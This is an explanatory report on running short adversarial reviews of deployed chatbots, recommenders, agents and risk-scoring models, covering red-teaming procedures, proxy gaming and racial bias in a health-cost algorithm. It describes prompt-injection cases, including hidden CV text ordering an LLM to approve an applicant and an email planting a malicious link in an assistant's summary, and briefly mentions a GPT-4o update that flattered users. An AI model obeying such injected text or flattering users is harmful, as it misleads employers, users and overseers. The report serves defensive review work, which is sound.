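# Short adversarial reviews of deployed AI systems: chatbots, recommenders, agentic workflows and risk-scoring models

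## What a short adversarial review of an AI system is

A short adversarial review is a time-limited examination of one AI system that is already in use. Reviewers state what the system optimises, work out who could exploit that and how, test the most likely routes to harm, and choose measures against them. The practice resembles, on a smaller scale, red teaming, which is structured testing where people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. It also borrows from computer security and from banks' checks on their statistical models.

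No single standard defines a short adversarial review. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, publishes guidance on AI red teaming, but its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page still describes a standardised methodology as something the project "will provide". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". So a team with little time has to assemble its method from longer procedures and from quick formats that security staff wrote for ordinary software.

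### Four kinds of system

A chatbot holds a conversation, now usually through a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text. One example is the assistant on a car dealer's website. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of an online guide to securing AI, discusses whether the dealer is bound by a price that a customer talks the bot into quoting.

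A recommender chooses what to show each person and in what order, as when a video app picks the next clip. In an agentic workflow, a language model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. For example, it might open an emailed invoice, look up the supplier and prepare the payment. A risk-scoring model, such as one a bank uses when somebody applies for a loan, turns facts about a person or a case into a number that estimates the chance of a bad outcome.

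The OWASP AI Exchange classifies recommenders as predictive AI, along with fraud detection, and puts agents in a separate category because they act over many steps, call tools and keep information between sessions. Real products can fit more than one category. An LLM that grades job applications is used as a scoring model but has weaknesses similar to a chatbot's, so its reviewers need to examine it as both.

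### The basic terms

Suppose the video app's developers tune it to raise minutes watched, which is then its *optimisation objective*. The *intended goal* is what the people responsible want, which may be closer to viewers being glad they spent the evening there. Minutes watched is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. An uploader who stretches a two-minute tip to twelve minutes is *gaming* the system, which means changing behaviour or data to get a better result from it without serving the goal. A security scan would find nothing wrong, because the uploader hasn't broken into anything.

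The uploader is one of the system's *actors*, which are any people, organisations or programs whose behaviour could lead the system to cause harm, on purpose or not. An *attack path* is the sequence from an actor's access, through a weakness, to a harmful result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an example. A recruiter's system asks an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate's access is the right to submit a CV, the weakness is that the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, and the harm is that the candidate gets an interview that should have gone to someone else. The CV enters the recruiter's prompt at a *trust boundary*, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part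 of the system.

This trick is called *prompt injection*, which means using text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when, as here, the text arrives in content the model reads. David C explains that an LLM has no separate channel for instructions. It predicts the next fragment of text from everything in the prompt, so there may never be a complete fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications for the third year in a row. As the title suggests, the ranking is based more on judgement about what could happen than on recorded incidents.

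A *control* is a measure that blocks an attack path, limits its damage, detects it or helps recovery. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place, and prompt injection always leaves some. Testers can express their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach a harmful result defined beforehand. They need a rate because the same attack on an LLM can fail on one try and succeed on the next.

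### Neighbouring kinds of testing

Several established exercises superficially resemble a short adversarial review. The easiest way to tell them apart is by their inputs and outputs.

In a penetration test, testers try to break into a running system with the owner's permission, then list the flaws they managed to exploit. The OWASP AI Exchange lists this as one of three separate strategies for testing AI security, alongside validating the model's performance and simulating attacks on the model. The distinction is less clear for agents, where the AI Exchange has penetration testers cover the model's reasoning, its tools, the underlying infrastructure, and the messages between agents. A short review can use such findings, but it also has to catch problems like the padded video, where the software works exactly as designed.

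A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks using a fixed rule, so that people can compare models. NIST considers benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which makes them attractive for a short review, but it concedes that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. A benchmark can also have a proxy problem of its own. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, warns that automatic grading can pull evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily and away from what they wanted to know. It asks evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and it does not cover red teaming. The car dealer learns little from a high benchmark score about whether a stranger can talk this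 particular bot into a bad price.

Banks check their models through statistical model validation. Validators examine a model's design, assumptions and data, and compare its estimates with what later happened. They then judge how reliable the model is, where its limits lie and whether it needs correcting. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, divides the work into conceptual soundness, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. None of these requires anyone to act as an applicant trying to fool the model. A credit model could pass all three on last year's applicants and still be easy to game once this year's applicants learn what raises a score. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-moving, so it helps with only some of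 the four kinds of system in this report.

In the same guidance, the Federal Reserve and its partners expect internal auditors to assess whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, without repeating the validators' work. An audit therefore produces findings about the organisation. An auditor can report that reviews happen on schedule without knowing whether last month's review missed an attack path.

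A short adversarial review is most similar to a full red-team exercise and differs mainly in size. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes a full exercise for systems built on LLMs. It involves a budget, system and network diagrams, an attack planner who is independent of the system's managers, and experts in the field where the system is used (for a medical system, doctors or lawyers who know medical law). It leads to a report, an improvement plan and, where necessary, another round of attacks. Before release, the institute wants the exercise to cover the whole system. After release, it accepts a narrower exercise aimed at particular scenarios, threats or attack methods, and tells teams to select and adapt the steps. This allowance for narrower exercises is the closest thing to an official basis for short reviews.

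The first edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) notes that red teams have limited people and time, so the failure of every attack they try does not guarantee that real attackers will fail too. This is especially true of a narrow review that tries only a few attacks.

### Three published procedures

The AI Exchange's general approach has eight steps. OWASP (2025) announced an earlier guide. In October 2026, OWASP published a second, more hands-on procedure, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which has eight phases. The Japanese guide has fifteen numbered steps in three groups. The table aligns the three by kind of work, but the fit is approximate because some steps span two rows.

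| Work | OWASP AI Exchange | OWASP manual | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 Objectives and scope | 1 Planning | 1 Decision to launch; 2 budget and people; 3 plan; 4 test environment; 5 escalation flow |
| Learn the system | 2 Understand the system | 2 Reconnaissance | Part of 3 |
| Find ways in | 3 Threats; 4 attack scenarios | 3 Attack surface mapping | 6 Risk scenarios; 7 attack scenarios |
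| Attack | 5 Test execution | 4 Exploitation; 5 persistence | 8 Attacks; 9 record keeping; 10 work after the attacks |
| Judge and report | 6 Risk assessment | 6 Impact assessment; 7 reporting | 11 Analysis; 12 draft report and review; 13 final report |
| Repair | 7 Prioritisation and mitigation; 8 retest | 8 Remediation | 14 Improvement plan; 15 follow-up |

The three share a basic structure but differ in which parts they describe in detail. The first third of the Japanese steps come before any risk analysis, which makes sense for an organisation that must hire outsiders, protect confidential data and agree on whom to call if a test goes wrong. The OWASP manual covers the attack itself in more detail. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explained its phases when the draft went out for comment. During reconnaissance, testers may infer the model's family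 from how it refuses unsafe requests. In the persistence phase, they check whether a compromise can outlast a single chat session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. At the end, they pair each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it and keep the successful attacks as tests for later versions.

The OWASP AI Exchange instructs teams testing agents to decide the minimum coverage at the start and to report the threats that nobody tested, because a gap in coverage is itself a finding. This may be the most useful instruction for a team in a hurry. A short review will leave many gaps, and listing them at least keeps a manager from assuming that the review found every problem.

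The procedures also cover different kinds of system. The Japanese guide is for systems that contain an LLM, and the OWASP manual is for generative AI, including agents. Of the three, only the AI Exchange covers predictive systems such as recommenders, and there it deals mainly with manipulated inputs, stolen models and tampered training data. The uploader with the padded video does none of these things in the usual sense. People who review recommenders and scoring models have less ready-made procedure to follow than people who review chatbots.

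### A format that fits in half an hour

The best published model for keeping a review short comes from outside AI. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs a *Rapid Risk Assessment* on its services. Under Mozilla's instructions, the person in charge books an hour, plans to finish in thirty minutes, and counts an initial meeting that needs more than sixty as a failure. Most sessions have two people, a risk analyst and someone who knows the service. More than four or five people would slow the session down.

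The agenda takes 21 to 31 minutes in total. The analyst spends the first minute on names, including that of the service's owner, whom Mozilla identifies as the person who would decide to turn the service off in an incident. The next five minutes cover what the service does, and the analyst should be able to restate it in words the owner accepts. The analyst then spends five to ten minutes listing every kind of data the service stores or handles, with a confidentiality class for each.

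The group spends another five to ten minutes on threat scenarios. It asks what would happen if all the data leaked, if the data were wrong or misleading, or if the data or the service disappeared. It then sets an impact level for reputation, productivity and money. Mainstream news coverage counts as maximum impact, technical news as high, and a batch of emails and bug reports as medium. In the last five minutes, the group makes recommendations and gives each a priority. All of this goes into one document, which belongs to the service's owner.

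Mozilla also deliberately leaves some things out. The group does not list security controls or judge how well they work, and it moves on if it has spent a minute discussing how to fix something. It does not record types of attacker. It spends little time on likelihood, because people get lost in "what if". This is a drawback, since Mozilla's own *Assessing Security Risk* describes likelihood as key to assessing risk, though harder to assess than impact. Nobody tests the system during the review, but if an impact is rated high or maximum, the analyst proposes a penetration test and a fuller threat model (a worked-out account of what could go wrong and who could cause it).

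Mozilla's format is a way of deciding how much to worry. An adversarial review must also cover the attackers and controls that Mozilla leaves out, and include some actual testing. It also needs a different starting point. Mozilla's analysts begin with data, which suits a service whose worst failure is a leak. A recommender can do its worst harm without a leak, by promoting the wrong things to millions of people, and only Mozilla's question about wrong or misleading data comes close to covering that. The small group, time limit, named owner and single document work well in an adversarial review too.

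### The order of work

A short review starts with the system's objective, whereas all three long procedures start with the testers' objectives. People game a system by exploiting the gap between what it optimises and what its owners want, and a reviewer who knows what the system rewards can guess who will try to get that reward. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators similarly advise people who build models to begin with a clear statement of purpose.

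Second, the reviewers trace attack paths from actors to harms and keep the few that look both likely and serious. Third, they test those paths on a system set up the way its users encounter it. The OWASP AI Exchange asks for the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and for repeated runs. The reviewers choose controls last, because nobody knows which paths are real until the tests are done. Somebody then has to accept or refuse the residual risk. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk from prompt injection, the job may not be a good one for an LLM.

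## Stating what the system optimises and what it is for

The first step is to write down the system's intended goal, the quantity it actually optimises, and the gap between them. This takes only a few lines, but the people who run a system do not always know what these are.

European law also separates a system's objectives from its purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, describe objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as the use its provider has in mind. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objectives of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its purpose is to help one department do its work. If the documents are out of date, the assistant can meet its objectives without helping the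 department.

### Ideal target and actual target

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) describe a practical way to find the gap between what a system optimises and what it is for. They wrote the playbook for hospitals, insurers and regulators who suspect an algorithm of racial bias, but the procedure works for any predictive model. The *actual target* is the variable the model predicts, and the *ideal target* is what it should predict, given the decision somebody will make with the result.

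They describe an imagined case based on their own work. A reviewer visits a hospital team that uses a "risk engine" and asks which specific variable it predicts. The team's leader, a little confused, answers that it predicts risk. The reviewer then learns from the developer's promotional material that the engine predicts each patient's health-care costs over the next year, which is the actual target. To find the ideal target, the reviewer asks what decision the engine helps the team make. The team uses the scores to identify patients whose health is likely to get worse and enrol them in a programme of extra help. The ideal target is therefore a need for care that extra help could meet.

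The leader in this story uses the score constantly but has never needed to know what it measures, and nobody is hiding anything. A reviewer should therefore keep asking until someone names the variable.

The results go into a table with four columns. These rows are a selection from the playbook, shortened.

| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the gap could cause bias |
|---|---|---|---|
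| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs and likely benefit | Total cost of care | The health system spends less on Black patients with the same need |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
| Predicting missed appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to attending |
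| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with doctors, billing practices and insurance |

The decision a system supports determines which errors are serious. In triage, a quick first look at a patient takes little effort, but leaving a critically ill person in the waiting room is dangerous. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, and turned their answers into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes available in the records. By this measure, the existing triage rules caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. In the extra-help programme, each wrongly chosen patient takes a place from somebody else, so the researchers cared about wrongly choosing patients as well as wrongly passing them over.

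The playbook also warns against relying on automation for this step. Basic checks can show that a model predicts its actual target badly for some group, but not that the target is wrong. A person has to state the ideal target and then measure the model against it.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped a hospital choose patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

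The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For each patient and year, the researchers had the algorithm's score, the data behind it, and the patient's later diagnoses, test results and costs. They also knew the algorithm's objective, which outsiders rarely know for a commercial product. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

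The algorithm met its own objective, which was to predict cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. The gap in illness was much larger. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

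Spending understates the needs of Black patients. On average, their care costs $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and childcare, and to problems of trust, communication and bias between Black patients and the health system. A model that predicts these costs accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

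To find out who lost places, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it whenever the White patient was healthier, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients the hospital would select automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The simulation used illnesses that doctors had already recorded, but a working replacement has to predict them. The researchers therefore trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest, changing only the target. Among patients scored at or above the 97th percentile, the Black share was 14.1 per cent when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic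 conditions. But this top group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending under the cost model and 12.1 per cent under the illness model, so an insurer interested only in expensive patients would have preferred the original target.

Doctors did very little to correct the scores, although the hospital consulted them about many patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

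The manufacturer had a case for predicting cost, because the programme existed partly to save money and the industry's own comparison of such algorithms judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes do not cut costs overall, and work mainly by preventing health crises. The manufacturer seems to have been persuaded. It repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients, found the same bias, and then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent. The dispute was about the programme's intended goal, and a hospital can discuss that in the first ten minutes of a review if somebody has written the goal down.

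### How proxies fail under pressure

A proxy gets worse when people try to raise the score, which nobody in the cost study was doing. This effect is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In its basic set-up, a "regulator" has a goal it cannot observe directly, so it selects by a metric instead.

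In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for cases where the noise happens to be high. If the goal and the noise both follow normal distributions centred on zero with the same spread, a case that scores 4 on the metric will score only 2 on the goal, on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. The hospital had a worse problem, because the difference between cost and need was not random and fell mostly on one group.

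*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric outside the range in which people observed it. A viewer who watches for forty minutes may well have enjoyed it more than one who watches for thirty, but that is weak evidence about someone who watches for nine hours. Sometimes the people who chose the metric fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, and sometimes the relationship between the metric and the goal changes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the readings no longer track the damage.

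In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, windy places suit windmills, but building enough windmills in one place will change the wind there. Similarly, a teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the metric without improving what students have learned.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs only when there is another party with different aims, and it is the mechanism that matters most in a short review. An adversary can also deliberately cause any of the other three.

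El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Long tails, where very large discrepancies are not so rare, favour the strong form.

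Neth's forthcoming *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple numerical example. The value of a situation is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The proxy counts only x. Maximising it reduces y to zero and brings x to about 4.25, so the total value is also about 4.25. If x and y both started at 3, value has fallen from 6. If both started at 2, value has risen slightly from 4, although a better balance would have given about 6.6. Optimising a proxy can therefore do some good and still miss most of the possible gain.

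Neth's example illustrates a more general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their model, when resources are limited and the optimisation settles on a final state, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. A department that counts only publications, for example, gets more papers but may lose originality. This is a good reason for reviewers to write down what the objective omits as well as what it contains.

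### From the gap to the people who would use it

The adversarial variant makes this a problem for security reviewers as well as data scientists. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is irrelevant to it. An agent with its own aims learns the metric, then puts forward cases where X is high and those aims are also served. The regulator selects for high scores and so selects the agent's cases. X may be useful to the agent only because the regulator selects on it.

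In the video app, X includes the padding, which would not benefit the uploader if the recommender did not count minutes. A reviewer can find other candidates for X by asking what could change the measure without changing progress toward the goal, and then who controls those things.

Manheim and Garrabrant put cases where the regulator's own reward gives people the motive in a separate category. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The distinction helps in choosing a fix. If the video app pays uploaders by the minute, it can change what it pays for, but that would do little to stop a propagandist who wants the audience for other reasons.

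An actor who knows how a system optimises can exploit it without breaking any rule. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) describes electricity markets that set production and prices by a known optimisation method. The owner of a power plant can schedule maintenance so that the method produces prices in the owner's favour, and Manheim cites Enron as having done this legally. Manheim also describes "accidental steering", in which several parties together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not foresee.

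The hospital's algorithm was also open to gaming, though Obermeyer and colleagues were not looking for it. It took in procedure codes, diagnosis codes and past costs, which all depend partly on how a clinic treats and bills its patients. A clinic that billed more for the same illness might well have raised its patients' scores. That is a guess, and reviewers write down the gap between what a system optimises and what it is for to produce guesses that somebody can check. Researchers who study strategic classification model this kind of response to scoring rules mathematically.

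Even prompt injection fits the pattern. A candidate who hides text in a CV exploits the gap between what the system is for, judging applicants, and what the model does, continuing a prompt. A team that looked only at this gap would miss attacks that don't depend on it, such as the use of a stolen password.

### Several layers of objective

A deployed system usually has more than one objective, because different people shaped it at different times. An AI company trained the model behind the car dealer's chatbot to predict text, and then probably to give answers that people rate highly. The dealer added written instructions, perhaps to be helpful and to discuss only cars. Managers may judge the bot by how many conversations lead to a showroom visit, and the person who maintains it may earn a bonus for cutting calls to the sales desk.

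These layers can conflict, and an actor can choose which one to target. A customer who wants an absurd price can exploit the model's training to be agreeable, regardless of the dealer's instructions about discounts. Training can also cause problems when nobody is exploiting it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. In a recommender, the business metric may be part of the ranking formula, as engagement weights that set how much each click or reply counts.

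Staff also influence what a system optimises. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they chose what to predict. The interviewees mostly started with whatever data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough, whereas textbooks describe starting with a concept and then finding a way to measure it. The data scientists weighed validity (whether the target captures the concept) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the target would transfer to other places.

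Interviewees were often more willing to compromise on validity than on predictive performance. Several had firm cut-offs for performance but none for validity. One required at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another interviewee, who was building a model of health complications from diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict and switched to kidney problems because the available blood markers tracked them closely. This was a research project to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter in a clinic. Reviewers would still do well to ask what the team first tried to predict.

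Office politics also affected the choice of target. One data scientist built a model of student "engagement" from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about their new features. The data scientist thought the combined measure was more valid but went back to a single outcome that colleagues regarded as hard data. These accounts show how a target can be chosen for reasons that the product's documentation would be unlikely to mention. They come from only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so they can't be used to estimate how common any of this is.

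### Finding the objective when nobody has written it down

Documents are the quickest place to look. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including the intended purpose, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and an account of whether the performance metrics are appropriate. That is close to what a reviewer needs, but few can count on it yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III will apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, reviewers may have to rely on system prompts, vendors' brochures, dashboards and bonus schemes.

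A reviewer can also infer what a system optimises from its behaviour. The European Commission accepts that some objectives are implicit, meaning that people can deduce them from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and that they may arise from training data or from interaction with the outside world. One of the data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues had built a tool to score school essays from one to six, using the field's most prominent measure of accuracy. The model almost never gave a six, because it did better on the measure by sticking to the middle scores. Some students rewrote an essay thirty to sixty times trying to get a perfect mark, and the data scientist eventually chose a different measure. A plot of the scores would have shown the problem without anyone having to read the code.

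In the playbook's chart for the same purpose, the reviewer ranks people by score along the horizontal axis and plots the ideal target on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. If the lines separate, people from different groups have different needs at the same score. When the ideal target is hard to measure, Obermeyer and colleagues substitute several imperfect measures, one at a time. In the cost case they tried blood sugar, blood pressure and other laboratory values, and most led to the same conclusion.

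A simpler check is to ask someone who knows the field what else affects the target. When Guerdan and colleagues asked their health-care interviewees about predicting how sick patients are from the length of their hospital stay, one replied that staffing and crowding in the emergency department also affect how long people stay. A data scientist can use a list of such irrelevant causes to find where the target is weak, and an adversarial reviewer can use it to find what an actor might try to change.

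Adding a second measure sometimes reveals the gaming itself. Another interviewee wanted to know which students were using a lesson's hints to finish questions without engaging with the material. Accuracy alone didn't show this, because a student can make an effort, use a hint and still get the question wrong. Engaged students took longer to respond, so the interviewee looked at accuracy, response time and hint use together.

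### Whether a complex system has an objective at all

A sceptic could object that a chatbot may not optimise any single quantity, because it goes through several kinds of training and then receives instructions that change with every customer. Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems are utility maximisers, meaning that they act to get the highest value on some single scale. The goal may be unclear too. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" among the main problems in giving machines the right values, and a hospital that wants both healthier patients and lower costs may never have decided how to trade one against the other.

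The objection is right about many systems, but it does not rule out a short review. Reviewers can work without knowing the system's true objective if they have a statement specific enough to yield predictions that could turn out false. For the video app, the statement might say that the company wants viewers to be glad they spent the evening there, while the recommender favours the videos it predicts people will watch for longest and managers answer for total viewing time. It might also note that viewing time can rise without satisfaction when videos are longer than they need to be, and that uploaders control the length.

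If this statement is right, then of two videos with the same content, the padded one will tend to reach more people. If a test doesn't show this, the statement is wrong or something else in the system outweighs the effect, and the reviewers should rewrite the statement. A vaguer statement, such as "the app optimises for engagement", would fit almost any result, so it would give the testers nothing to test. Being specific is still risky, because a team with two days will mostly test the paths that its statement suggests. If the engineers and the product managers disagree about what the system optimises, it is safer to write down both versions and test where they differ.

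## Tracing attack paths from possible harms

Once a team has written down what a system optimises, it has to work out how somebody could turn that into harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the harmful results a system could produce and working backwards to the ways an adversary could bring them about, as Microsoft's AI red team does. If the team instead tried each attack on a list of known ones, many would have no serious consequence in the system at hand.

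Reviewers identify possible harms by asking what the system can do and where people use it. The same LLM could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a mistake matters far more in a patient record. Capabilities also affect which attacks are worth trying. Larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't, so testing a small model with encoded instructions would probably waste time. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make it easier for users to get around their safety training.

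### Microsoft's scheme and the email assistant

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack with a five-part scheme, and illustrate it with an assistant that summarises a user's emails.

The *system* is the whole product under test, including the software around the language model. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate, in this case a scammer.

*Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe what the actor does, in increasing detail. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gathering information. A technique is a method, and a procedure is the exact series of steps needed to repeat it. The scammer's technique is indirect prompt injection, using hidden text in an email to get the assistant to put a malicious link in its output.

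The *weakness*, as in the CV example, is that LLMs often fail to tell instructions from data. The *impact* depends on the link. If the user clicks it, the scammer might steal data or install malicious software on the user's computer.

A reviewer working backwards would start with a user who clicks a malicious link because the assistant supplied it. This can only happen if the assistant can show links and text in the mailbox can influence what it shows. The scammer also has to get text into the mailbox, which requires only the user's address.

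Real attacks are often more complicated than this scheme. One attack may combine several techniques and exploit several weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage other teams to use only the parts that help them.

### Listing what the system touches

A team needs an inventory of the system's parts, because it will miss any attack path that runs through a part it has forgotten. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) suggests asking how somebody could corrupt, manipulate or intercept data as it moves through the system, and what risks come with parts made by other companies. It treats every connection between an AI component and an existing system as a possible weakness. A first inventory for the email assistant might look like this.

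| What to list | In the email assistant | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's requests; emails and attachments from anybody | Who can put text in front of the model? |
| Outputs | Summaries, sometimes with links | Who acts on them, and do they check first? |
| Data stores | The mailbox; any memory of earlier sessions | What could leak, and could planted text stay there? |
| Permissions | Reading mail; perhaps sending or deleting it | What could a misled assistant do without asking? |
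| Trust boundaries | The point where a stranger's email joins the user's request in the prompt | Does the system treat the two differently? |

How serious a path is often depends on the assistant's permissions. A scammer still needs the user to click if the assistant can only write summaries, but may not need the user if it can also send mail.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that an LLM which receives untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. A team that accepts this can spend less time debating whether a stranger could fool the model and more time working out what would happen if one did.

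The inventory should also include ordinary software. Microsoft's team found an outdated component for handling video files in a video-processing service built on generative AI. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file and possibly reached the company's internal resources. A team that listed only the AI model's inputs and outputs would have missed this weakness because it had nothing to do with the model.

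### People who cause harm by accident

The list of actors should include ordinary users. Microsoft's team imitates both ordinary users and attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that the accidental user wasn't expecting it and may be more vulnerable.

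In one operation, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and recorded the genders by hand to see whether the generator followed stereotypes.

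Accidents can also cause the harms that security teams worry about. Infosecurity Magazine reports that sensitive information typically leaks from LLM applications when users enter personal data or passwords by mistake and the application later reveals them to someone else. Reviewers who consider only deliberate theft might never ask what employees paste into the chatbot.

### What catalogues add and where they mislead

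Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI. They are most useful after the team has listed the possible harms, because the team can then search the catalogues for routes to those harms that it had not thought of.

The most detailed is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Version 2026.07 groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to the final impact, and labels each by the kind of system it applies to: predictive, generative, agentic or ordinary enterprise computing (MITRE, 2026). MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so a review should record which version it used. Microsoft's team also consults ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. ATT&CK version 20 came out in October with new AI-focused techniques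 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

ATLAS also labels techniques by maturity as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", and visitors to its website can filter by these labels. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence that a technique works, and a feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The labels do not measure difficulty. ATLAS marks collecting publicly available models and data as realized, but marks reading a target's published research papers as only feasible, although anyone with an internet connection can do it.

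NIST's taxonomy is more useful for checking an attack path than for finding one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access, abilities and knowledge. A reviewer can check each proposed path against these categories. For example, corrupting a loan model's training data requires access that an ordinary applicant may not have. The taxonomy covers predictive AI in detail, which helps when reviewing scoring models. It leaves out failures with no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues do not regard their list as complete.

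The best-known catalogues are OWASP's two Top 10 lists, and many products need both. OWASP released the list for agentic applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025) and a new edition of the list for LLM applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, the LLM list covers models used as components of an application, and the agentic list covers models that act on their own through tools and memory.

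A threat's rank on the LLM list is a poor guide to the risk it poses in a particular system. Invicti explains that the ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that attackers are less interested in prompt injection than practitioners fear.

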